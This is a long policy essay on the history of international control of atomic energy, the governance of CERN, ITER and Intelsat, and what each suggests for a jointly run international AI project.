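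The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity and development agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Their study, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

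The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They concluded unanimously that it would fail. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium, so most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb. An inspector would have to work out what the owners meant to do with the product. One estimate was that a single plant separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, and probably students too.

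The consultants thought good people would not want inspection work, because its rewards were "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also thought inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret work.

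### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and all the plants that could produce bomb material, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research and running small reactors. They could also run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority, though about half of all atomic power would have to come from the Authority's own plants.

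Joint ownership would have made the inspector's job much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". Nobody would have to prove bad intentions, and other countries would have time to respond. The Authority would also know what to look for, because its own scientists would work at the front of the field. The consultants expected interesting work to attract able staff whom a pure police force could not.

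The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the proposed Atomic Development Authority almost no means of defending itself. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. This could remove the advantage of cheating first, but it would also bring every host country closer to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build one, while a country that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, which would leave everyone else with less warning.

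The design also relied on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would still produce power but not readily explode. They admitted that a determined country could reverse this with effort. Within two weeks of publication, public doubt led the bomb project's military head, General Leslie Groves, to call leading scientists together to review the question, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe write that the technique does not work as the plan assumed. Without it, even the licensed power stations would have needed much closer supervision.

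### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal. His speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but moved the emphasis to punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a proposal that began with disarmament.

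| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | The Authority, from the mine onwards | The Authority, but private firms could keep mines and refineries | Each country, under a ban on making or using bombs |
| Response to violations | Other countries see the signal and act | Penalties fixed in advance | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
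| Veto in the Security Council | Left open | None for violators | Kept |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The US gives them up once controls and penalties are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The veto caused the most public argument. Under the United Nations Charter, any of five great powers could block penalties, including penalties against itself. Baruch wanted no veto over penalties for atomic violations, insisting that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought it was pointless, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, even by going to war. But Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he could hardly give way.

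The order of the plan's steps mattered more. The Authority's first task would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and was free to make more. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. This imbalance predated Baruch, though he made it harder to accept. The consultants had also put raw materials first and left the United States free to go on making bombs for an unspecified time. Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, nevertheless list it among Baruch's changes.

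On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto. The plan's failure also prolonged Britain's exclusion, because Congress had made sharing conditional on international safeguards.

### Why the plan failed

Baruch probably didn't decide the outcome, although one explanation blames him. The consultants' plan had relied on openness and cooperation, and his appointment three months later turned it into something closer to an ultimatum. But historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that Stalin committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, months before Baruch became involved. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Soviet documents in the University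 of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

American commitment was weak too. Many officials valued the atomic monopoly and thought it would last. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

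Other explanations would apply even if the negotiators were sincere. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb Soviet plants, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive attack. Soviet officials also expected the United States to control any United Nations body in practice, since it and its allies dominated the organisation. A plan carried out in stages had to favour one side at each stage, because only the United States had the bomb.

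Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that better policymaking alone would not have saved it. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a different Soviet leader. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and that this is a single case. Their conclusion seems right for 1946, but it applies less to 1944, when Bohr wanted to open talks before anyone had a bomb to give up. Roosevelt and Churchill never proposed such talks to Stalin, who might have refused then as well.

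### What carries over to AI

The argument against relying on inspection applies well to AI. Developers use the same chips and methods to train a useful model and a dangerous one, so an inspector again has to judge what the owners intend. An agency that only inspects would also know less than the companies. Chatham House had this worry about a public testing body.

The consultants' remedy is harder to apply to AI because it depended on uranium, a scarce material that had few commercial uses in 1946. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but businesses everywhere use them, so possessing them could not in itself be a warning sign. Researchers who model exclusive AI projects on the 1946 plans must draw the line somewhere else, for instance at the size of a training run, and would have to keep moving it as algorithms improved. The consultants expected their own line to move, which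 is one reason they wanted the Authority to do research.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that nuclear work is easier to verify than AI, and that governments can control its supply chain with less disruption to industry. Nuclear tests and missile sites are visible from outside a country, while a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are computing. But this advantage was limited in the 1940s. The United States knew so little about the Soviet programme that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Even though nuclear work was easier to verify, countries would have had to trust an untested inspection system.

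Everyone would have noticed if a government seized a reactor, and that government would still have needed months to make a bomb. By contrast, someone who steals an AI model leaves the original in place and can run the copy at once, given enough chips. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Countries might therefore always be tempted to leave a joint AI project.

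An agreement on AI could be easier to reach than one on atomic weapons was in 1946, because today's leading developers are closer to one another in capability than the United States and the Soviet Union were, and no side would have to begin by giving up a monopoly. But private companies do most of the work on AI, and no AI disaster has yet made the danger as plain as Hiroshima did, which could make agreement harder.

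The consultants expected interesting work to draw good scientists into the Authority and keep them alert to danger. That expectation deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the work at Los Alamos was absorbing and the staff were excellent, yet almost all of them kept building the bomb after the reason many had joined was gone. A joint AI laboratory would probably recruit in the same way, and it would need some other means of making its staff ask whether to continue.

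A more modest approach is to give up on a single owner. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. Governments eventually took that route with nuclear technology when they set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to limit the spread of weapons. It did not stop the countries that already had bombs from building more. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

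## CERN and ITER, two joint laboratories

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so nobody found out whether scientists from rival countries could have run it together. Two laboratories with peaceful aims offer some evidence. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, has studied subatomic particles near Geneva since 1954 and has kept its founding purpose. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, was first proposed in the 1980s, and its members have committed tens of billions of euros to a machine that has yet to run. The two projects have similar treaties, but CERN's members contribute mostly money, while ITER's contribute mostly parts.

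### What CERN's members agreed

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) commits the members to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The Convention also limits CERN to a short list of activities, chiefly building and running particle accelerators.

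Each member has one vote in the governing Council, whatever it pays. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, but approving a new programme or appointing a director-general takes two thirds of all members. With the 24 members CERN had in late 2024, that meant 16 votes, so it took nine members to block a programme. Changing the Convention is harder, because every member must accept the amendment in writing. The members have amended it once, with effect from 1971, mainly to allow a second laboratory and a larger accelerator.

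These rules make CERN's aim very hard to change but its programme fairly easy. The Convention originally planned a large accelerator that would exceed 10 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of particle energy). Protons in today's Large Hadron Collider have reached 6,800 gigaelectronvolts, and the members did not have to rewrite CERN's purpose to make that possible.

Every three years the Council sets each member's contribution according to its recent national income. A member that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The money goes into one budget in Swiss francs, and CERN's managers spend it with suppliers they choose and can change if necessary. Members still want contracts for their own firms, and the purchasing rules give some preference to countries that have received too little work.

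Staff may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to influence them. But most scientists who use CERN are not on its staff. They belong to a community of around 17,000 researchers who work mainly from their home institutions, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*.

### Why CERN's purpose has lasted

More than seventy years after its founding, CERN still does open, civilian particle physics. One explanation is that its rules had little to do with this. Particle physics has produced few results that an army could use or a company could sell, so members have had little reason to keep them secret or to take over the laboratory. The founders also left sensitive matters out of the collaboration, since the Convention lets a member withhold any information that it thinks would harm its security.

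That is probably most of the answer, although the World Wide Web is an awkward case. Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web at CERN in 1989, and in 1993 CERN made the software free for anyone to use. The Web turned out to be enormously valuable, but few people in 1993 could have guessed how valuable, so CERN's members never had to choose between openness and an offer they knew to be worth a fortune.

The wording of CERN's purpose may have helped too. Anyone can check whether CERN publishes its results, and thousands of university physicists would soon notice if it stopped. A promise to benefit humanity is less definite, so outsiders would find it harder to check. A "CERN for AI" would find a publication rule hard to copy, because releasing its models would give them to everyone its members feared.

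### The break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes had worked there under formal agreements since 1967. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In spring 2023 the experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). In December 2023 the Council decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when their agreements expired. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November.

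About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion. By 2024, fewer than 500 would have to stop, according to a CERN spokesman, while Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) gave a figure of 350. About 90 had found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and pay for equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had planned to supply.

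CERN continued to work with Russians employed by institutes outside Russia. It also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries. Existing work with Dubna continues, but the two may not start new projects. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, objected that nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia, and that it worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist, welcomed the remaining link as a channel of communication. He and other critics thought the wider break with Russia betrayed CERN's historic role of bringing scientists together across borders.

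Both sides could appeal to CERN's purpose. The Convention bars military work and provides for collaboration "among European States". It doesn't mention making peace, though many physicists had come to see that as part of CERN's purpose. The Council at least changed course openly, announcing its decision almost a year before the Russian agreement ended.

### ITER's smaller goal and seven members

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER's magnets are meant to hold a cloud of hydrogen at about 150 million degrees inside a ring-shaped chamber. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to work together on fusion (Khatchadourian, *A Star in a Bottle*, 2014).

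ITER's early design aimed at ignition, a state in which the fuel keeps itself hot without outside heating, and would have cost $10 billion. Republicans hostile to international projects had gained control of the US Congress, and some American fusion scientists quietly lobbied against the project because they feared for their own research budgets. Congress cut the funding, and the United States withdrew in 1999.

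By then the project had begun to design a smaller machine at half the price. The new design, finished in 2001, gave up on ignition and aimed instead to release ten times the energy put into the fuel. The project changed this goal openly, because it had to cut costs. The United States came back in 2003. The project was less open about the new price, which was meant only to guide how the partners divided the work and left out real manufacturing costs. According to Khatchadourian, almost everyone involved knew it was far too low.

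The European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. Its stated purpose is to demonstrate "the scientific and technological feasibility of fusion energy for peaceful purposes" (text accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006).

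| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Shares based on national income, mostly in cash | Europe about 45%, the other six about 9% each, mostly in components |
| Votes | One per member, with two thirds needed for major decisions | Unanimity on the total budget, cost shares and director-general; votes weighted by contribution on many other matters if consensus fails |
| Changing the treaty | All members must accept | All members must ratify |
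| Leaving | Possible once the Convention had been in force for seven years | Possible after ten years, except for Europe as host, but the member still owes its share of construction |
| Expulsion | By a two-thirds vote, if a member fails to meet its obligations | No procedure |

The members had started trading work and posts before they signed. Japan had wanted the reactor on its own soil. When Japan gave up that demand, Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share would justify. Europe also gave Japanese suppliers some of its own work, equivalent to about 10% of construction costs, according to a paper by the European Commission.

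### How the members divided one machine

Each ITER member contributes through its own domestic agency, which hires manufacturers and delivers finished components. The central organisation in France then has to assemble about ten million parts. There was no central budget for the whole project, so the central engineers controlled the design but not most of the money spent on building it.

ITER's members joined partly to give their industries experience with fusion technology, so each member's agency competed for the most advanced work. Khatchadourian describes how they split systems that a single manufacturer should have built. As of 2014, the plan was for South Korea to make two of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the hot fuel, and for Europe to make the other seven. When European engineers proposed to build the whole inner wall, a Chinese official took offence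 at the suggestion that China couldn't make one, and China got part of the wall.

Once several countries were building one system, they had to negotiate every design change. Making one country's part cheaper often made another's more expensive, and the central engineers had "little more than the power of persuasion" to resolve these disputes. The European agency preferred bolts to welds in some parts of the vessel because bolts cost less. It also wanted to halve the thickness of the concrete slab under the reactor. The French nuclear regulator judged the thinner slab unsafe, and ITER's engineers spent six months finding room for a different supporting structure in a machine whose components they had already designed.

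The central solenoid, a thousand-ton magnet, is a longer example of the same problem. The United States was to build it from cable supplied by Japan. The magnet has to survive 60,000 pulses of current, but the cable that two Japanese companies sent for testing in 2010 was degrading after 6,000. American officials found a supplier in New Jersey whose material tested well in 2012 and urged Japan to buy it, but Japan refused to spend that much of its contribution in the United States. After more than two years of discussion and trials, the engineers got the Japanese cable to work by twisting it more tightly.

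These compromises also threatened the project's goal. Each small gap between components lets more neutrons escape from the fuel and heat the magnets, which work only when extremely cold. Joe Snipes, an ITER physicist, expected operators to lower the reactor's performance before it became dangerous, which would limit its maximum power. Each member could make a weaker reactor more likely by changing its own part, even though none had proposed one.

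The treaty's staffing clause did not prevent any of this, although it is worded almost identically to CERN's. Osamu Motojima, the director-general from 2010, complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best person regardless of nationality. The Council's chairman, Robert Iotti, answered that Motojima had always had the power to do so but had not always resisted political pressure. Motojima also wanted to move control from the agencies to the centre. The agencies would not give up control until the centre became more effective, which was difficult without more control.

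### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

The ITER Agreement requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to examine the project's management. In October 2013 a team under William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team called the leadership weak, and its 11 recommendations included replacing Motojima and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). An Indian team had reported many of the same management problems in 2011. In the year to August 2013, ITER met only 52% of its milestones for all components, but 92% of those for the most critical ones (IFPiLM's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*).

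This time the Council acted, and in February 2014 it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. Iotti said that the Council's attitude had changed since 2011. Dianne Feinstein, the senator who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the American funds, had made part of the 2014 payment conditional on the reforms, and in April she threatened to cut all of the next year's $150 million. Fusion Power Associates' *GAO Completes ITER Review* (2014) reported from a congressional audit that the estimated cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006 and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. The regular assessments had identified the problems, but a threat from one paying member probably did much to persuade the Council to act.

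In March 2015 the ITER Council appointed Bernard Bigot, a French science administrator, as director-general and endorsed an action plan (Fusion for Energy, *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*). Bigot gained more authority over technical decisions and set up an executive board with the heads of the domestic agencies. The members also created a reserve fund to pay for design changes, which finally gave the central organization money to settle disputes. Bigot said that every day spent waiting for a decision on design or procurement cost the project more than $1 million (E&E News, *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*).

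Despite the reforms, ITER fell further behind schedule. The original plan was to spend €5 billion and start in 2016, according to Scientific American. A revised plan set the start for 2025, but engineers then found defective welds in cooling pipes and misaligned surfaces where the vessel's sectors were to join (Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*). A European Commission official had already blamed delays on late deliveries of one-of-a-kind components and shortfalls in members' contributions, according to Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear*. The shortfalls come from the way members pay, but late components could have delayed any project of this kind.

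In July 2024 Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, presented another schedule, which would add about €5 billion to the cost. Research is now due to begin in 2034 instead of 2025, with a more complete machine than the earlier plan called for at the start. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that together should produce large amounts of energy, moved from 2035 to 2039.

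### ITER in 2026

Assembly has since gone better. In July 2026, ITER installed the sixth of the nine modules that make up the reactor's core, almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)), and Europe delivered its last vessel sector by October. Workers installed the seventh module in late November. The last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

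European auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution to ITER had grown by a further €4.2 billion, to €25.8 billion. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out a plan to have rules and financing ready by 2034 for companies to build the EU's first commercial fusion plants, as Feore reported in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026). ITER should begin its research that same year. Its written purpose has not changed, but if companies start building plants before it has results, a demonstration that fusion is feasible will be worth less than its founders expected.

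### Cash or components

When members contribute components instead of money, each has a reason to put its own savings ahead of the project. Suppose a member with a 9% share can save €10 million by making its part in a way that delays assembly by 30 days, and each day of delay costs the project €1 million. If the members split the cost of delay by share, this member pays €2.7 million of the €30 million and comes out €7.3 million ahead, while the project as a whole loses €20 million. Europe, with its 45% share, would pay €13.5 million for the same delay and would do better to avoid it. If all the money were in a common budget, the 9% member would share the saving as well as the cost, so it would lose €1.8 million overall and have the same interest as the other members in avoiding the delay.

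A common budget also lets a laboratory change suppliers. If ITER had been buying the solenoid's cable itself, it could have ordered the American material as soon as the tests came back. Under ITER's arrangement, changing suppliers meant that one government had to spend its money on another country's industry.

Contributing components instead of cash has political advantages. Legislators find it easier to approve money that will be spent at home, and each member learns to make something difficult, which is a large part of why members join. ITER might never have attracted seven members if each had been asked to send cash to France. CERN also relies on some contributed components, as the 50 million francs' worth of missing Russian equipment showed. But ITER depends on them far more heavily, which makes it harder for ITER to part with a member.

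The war in Ukraine put both laboratories under pressure over their ties with Russia. CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse and made up for the lost contributions. ITER kept Russia as a member, and in June 2026 it signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) explains this partly by ITER's rules, which let a member leave but don't let the others expel it. Russia's status also differed, since it was a full member of ITER but only an observer at CERN. Russia also supplies ITER with specialised technology. *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), published by the Russian outlet Век, reports that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in December 2026 that the project was impossible without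 Russia, which makes components that no other country does. He was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg, which gave him some reason to be polite about Russia's role. Even so, several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to reduce its dependence on Russia in the project.

Partners in a joint AI project would face a similar choice if some of them offered data centres on their own soil instead of money. Chips are more standard than fusion magnets, so the others could replace a lost data centre more easily than a lost magnet. But the host could switch off the data centre during a dispute or use it for its own work. It would be much harder for a partner to withdraw or divert cash it had already paid into a common budget.

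## Intelsat, a jointly owned satellite network

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its members paid in cash, as CERN's mostly do, but expected to earn the money back because the network sold telephone circuits and television links. They founded it in 1964, replaced its terms in 1973 as they had promised, and turned it into a private company in 2001.

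### Why the United States shared

The United States had the money and the technology to build a satellite network alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958. COMSAT, the company that Congress set up to build the network, raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, as much as the partners expected the first satellites to cost. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States faced no substantial foreign pressure to share, and American officials committed to a joint system before consulting any partners or having a serious plan for one.

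American officials mainly wanted a victory over the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He accepted their proposals for a moon landing and a global satellite system. The system would carry American culture to countries that might otherwise turn to communism, and it would be better propaganda if those countries joined it than if the United States imposed it on them. American officials also needed other countries' help. Foreign governments would have to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

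The US government also wanted to forestall a medium-altitude network planned by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. Satellites at that altitude move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T's network would probably have linked the United States and Europe sooner than any alternative, but the company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, which also appealed to the American armed forces. The government got the geostationary system it wanted through Intelsat.

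COMSAT was a private company with the public task of setting up a global commercial system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable", according to its booklet about its first fifteen years (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone companies held half its shares and the general public held the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The negotiations were quick, partly because the United States kept them small. It avoided the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might have caused delays and developing countries would have wanted one vote each. The poor countries whose goodwill the United States hoped to win therefore had no part in writing the first terms. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a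 counterweight. The founders signed in August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT.

### How the members ran the network

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints Intelsat's founding documents. Each government either invested directly or named a telephone company or public agency to invest for it. The investors owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions. They also paid for the channels they used, at rates high enough to cover running costs, repay the capital and give a return on it. The repayments and returns were divided by investment share, so an investor whose share of the investment exceeded its share of use could make money from heavier users.

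COMSAT managed the network under a committee of investors. It drew up the plans and, as by far the largest investor, cast most of the votes on them. Under the agreement, however, COMSAT needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000 and other members' votes to set its own fee as manager.

Intelsat avoided disputes over who would build each part, which later slowed ITER. COMSAT invited bids and bought the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among members in proportion to their shares only when bids matched in quality, price and timing. Countries with weak space industries got less work as a result, but no government could insist on making a part that someone else made better. From 1973, Intelsat instead had to choose between equally good bids in whatever way would encourage worldwide competition.

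Contractors had to disclose the inventions and data that came out of Intelsat's work, and firms in any member country could use them without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own network. Members could therefore learn to supply the joint project without gaining a free right to use that knowledge to build a competing network. The sharing rule did not cover rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads.

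### The votes

Each member's votes equalled its investment share, which the founders based on expected use. They estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting the domestic calls raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The annex to the 1964 agreement gives the United States 61.0% of the votes. Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%, which is inconsistent with the guaranteed minimum of about 50.5% that it also reports. New members could take at most 17% between them, and all the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could fall to 83% of its opening level. That would reduce 61.0% to 50.6%, in line with the reported minimum, but would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%, leaving the United States without a majority.

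| Members | Opening share | Share once new members held 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | 0% | 17.0% |

A simple majority settled ordinary questions, so COMSAT could win those alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, budgets, charges and large contracts, needed a total at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's vote, or 73.5% at the start. The other members could not reach that without COMSAT, and COMSAT needed some European votes, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. European countries could block a decision only by staying together. If everyone else sided with COMSAT, all seven of the largest European investors had to withhold their votes.

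For some decisions, the required margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply exactly that, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. A boycott would not have worked either, since the same three countries and the United States were just enough for a quorum. The lower margin applied only to decisions about the first satellites and achieving basic global coverage, but decisions about later generations of satellites always required the full 12.5 points.

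Europe's influence could still weaken as Intelsat grew. The margins that forced COMSAT to seek allies in 1964 were fixed in percentage points, so they did not shrink along with the founders' shares. Once new members held 17%, COMSAT could have found its 12.5 points among them without a single European vote, provided the small members had formed groups large enough to sit on the committee.

Members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. This might mean that they agreed, or that those who expected to lose gave way before a vote.

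### Renegotiating as planned

European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, so it was willing to give up influence later in exchange for control at the start.

The 1964 agreement made this promise fairly specific. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Whatever the conference decided, the network had to stay open to every country in the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to help determine general policy.

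Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States had little to lose from slow talks. Forethought writes that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970. They held three conferences between 1969 and 1971 and built their final draft on a compromise from Japan and Australia. The new agreement took effect only in February 1973, so the United States kept its advantages three years longer than planned.

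Meanwhile, Intelsat built the global network its founders had promised. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, two years after the target date but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set permanent terms that ended American control. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, however much it used the network. Important decisions usually needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but the United States now needed three allies to be sure of stopping a proposal. COMSAT stayed on as a contractor for six years and then handed management to Intelsat's own staff.

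A new Assembly of Parties gave each government one vote, an equality the United States had avoided in 1964. But on general policy and long-term aims, the Assembly could only make recommendations to the board. Investors and heavy users kept control of budgets and satellites.

The members also openly loosened their commitment to a single network. The preamble to the 1971 text kept the original goal of "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", but the agreement let members set up separate international systems after consulting the others. The Assembly would consider whether a new system might cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat and then make a recommendation.

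Planned renegotiation let the founders act quickly without settling every dispute first. It worked for Intelsat partly because the United States, the strongest partner, expected to grow weaker anyway. Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a model for building AGI, accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance in AI is growing. Its partners would also have reason to doubt a promise of later influence, because the early years of an AI project could determine who was able to enforce it. Interim terms that expired on a fixed date would put more pressure on the leader to renegotiate, but the project might stop if the talks failed.

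### Competition and privatisation

In the 1960s Intelsat's near-monopoly depended on American rockets as well as on the treaty. A 1965 presidential memorandum restricted launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, and European countries had no rocket of their own that could carry a geostationary communications satellite until Ariane in 1979. Although Intelsat was jointly owned, the United States could deny a launch to anyone in the Western alliance who wanted to compete with it.

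Intelsat gradually faced more competition. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and American companies had one by 1974. Eutelsat, a European regional network, began operating in the early 1980s. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. During the 1990s Intelsat lost its ordinary telephone traffic to cables and turned to other services, especially in regions without cables.

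Intelsat's equal-price rule made competition harder to survive. Under the 1971 agreement, every customer paid the same rate for the same type of use. Suppose a circuit cost Intelsat $50 on a busy Atlantic route and $150 on a route to remote islands, and that it sold equal numbers of both. A single price of $100 would cover its costs. If a cable company offered Atlantic circuits at $60, Intelsat could match that price on both routes and take in $120 for every pair of circuits that cost it $200. Or it could keep its price, lose the Atlantic customers, and lose $50 on each island circuit it still sold.

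The rule therefore helped poor countries as long as Intelsat had few competitors. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, they also fell in poor ones, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Forethought gives this as one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat. The other is the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less need to win goodwill through satellites. But Reagan had opened the market in 1984, during the Cold War, so American support for a single public network had weakened before its original motive disappeared.

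In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company that would compete with it. On 18 July 2001 it transferred the rest of its satellites, its customer contracts and its other operating assets to a private company, which kept the name Intelsat.

### The duty to serve everyone

The governments kept a small supervisory organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company still served the public. The company signed a Public Services Agreement that required it to maintain global coverage and connections, serve its "lifeline" customers (mostly poor or poorly connected countries that relied on Intelsat) and give all customers access without discrimination. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) explains that the company accepted these duties in return for the satellites and the use of the members' orbital positions and radio frequencies.

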